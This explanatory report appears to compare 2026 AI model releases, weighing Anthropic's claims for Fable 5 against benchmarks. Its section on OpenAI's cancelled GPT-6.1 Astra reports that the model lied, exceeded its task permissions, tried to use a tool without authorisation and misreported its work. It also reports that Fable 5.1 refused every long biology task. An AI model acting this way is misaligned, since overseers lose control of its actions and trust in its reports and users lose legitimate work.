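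Fable 5's lead over the previous public model, Opus 4.8, looks modest. It scored about four points higher on Artificial Analysis's index and about five points higher on Vals AI's. It was in "a technical tie with Opus" on a programmer's personal benchmark, AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026). It tied with Kimi K3 on Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games.

These small gaps don't refute the much larger ones Anthropic published in April. Opus 4.8 is a later model than Opus 4.6, so using it as the baseline leaves out part of the improvement since Opus 4.6. The composite scores also include fallback answers from Opus 4.8 itself, but at a fallback rate of 8%, these shrink the gap by less than a tenth if the flagged tasks are typical.

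A better check would be to compare Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, chosen so that the filters don't affect them. If Anthropic is right that the June model is at least as strong as Mythos Preview, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.6 would be a rough upper limit for Mythos Preview's lead in April. A small lead would count heavily against Anthropic's first claims. A large lead would support them but wouldn't prove them, because some of the improvement could have come between April and June.

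Outsiders cannot make the same check of Mythos Preview's ability to attack software, which was Anthropic's main reason for withholding it. In Anthropic's tests, classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. Partners could use Mythos 5 without those classifiers, but *Behold Mythos!* found no independent evaluations of it at the time of release. The biology abilities of later Fable models are similarly hard to check. LatchBio reported that Fable 5.1 refused every long task in its biology tests.

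### GPT-6.1 Astra, which never came out

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal, cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps without permission* (Gangwar, 2026), reported that the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. At the end of September, the press reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release. The model didn't meet safety standards, according to the New York Times, cited in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

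Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) attributes a more detailed account to Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI. In her account, the model didn't reliably stay within the permissions it had for a task, and there were problems with how it reported on its work afterwards. In one test it tried to use a tool or service without proper authorisation. These behavioural faults are compatible with a large gain in ability, but they don't measure whether there was one.

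For o3 and Fable 5, outsiders could test a related model within months. ARC Prize's list of results up to 20 November includes the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol and the later GPT-6.2 models, but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. The comparison doesn't include GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model. Origo says that OpenAI may use GPT-6.1 Astra's base to train later models, but even if GPT-6.2 Astra came from that base, further training could have raised or lowered its abilities. The outside evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November could still compare GPT-6.1 Astra with GPT-6 Astra if OpenAI has kept the GPT-6.1 Astra checkpoint and lets them run it.
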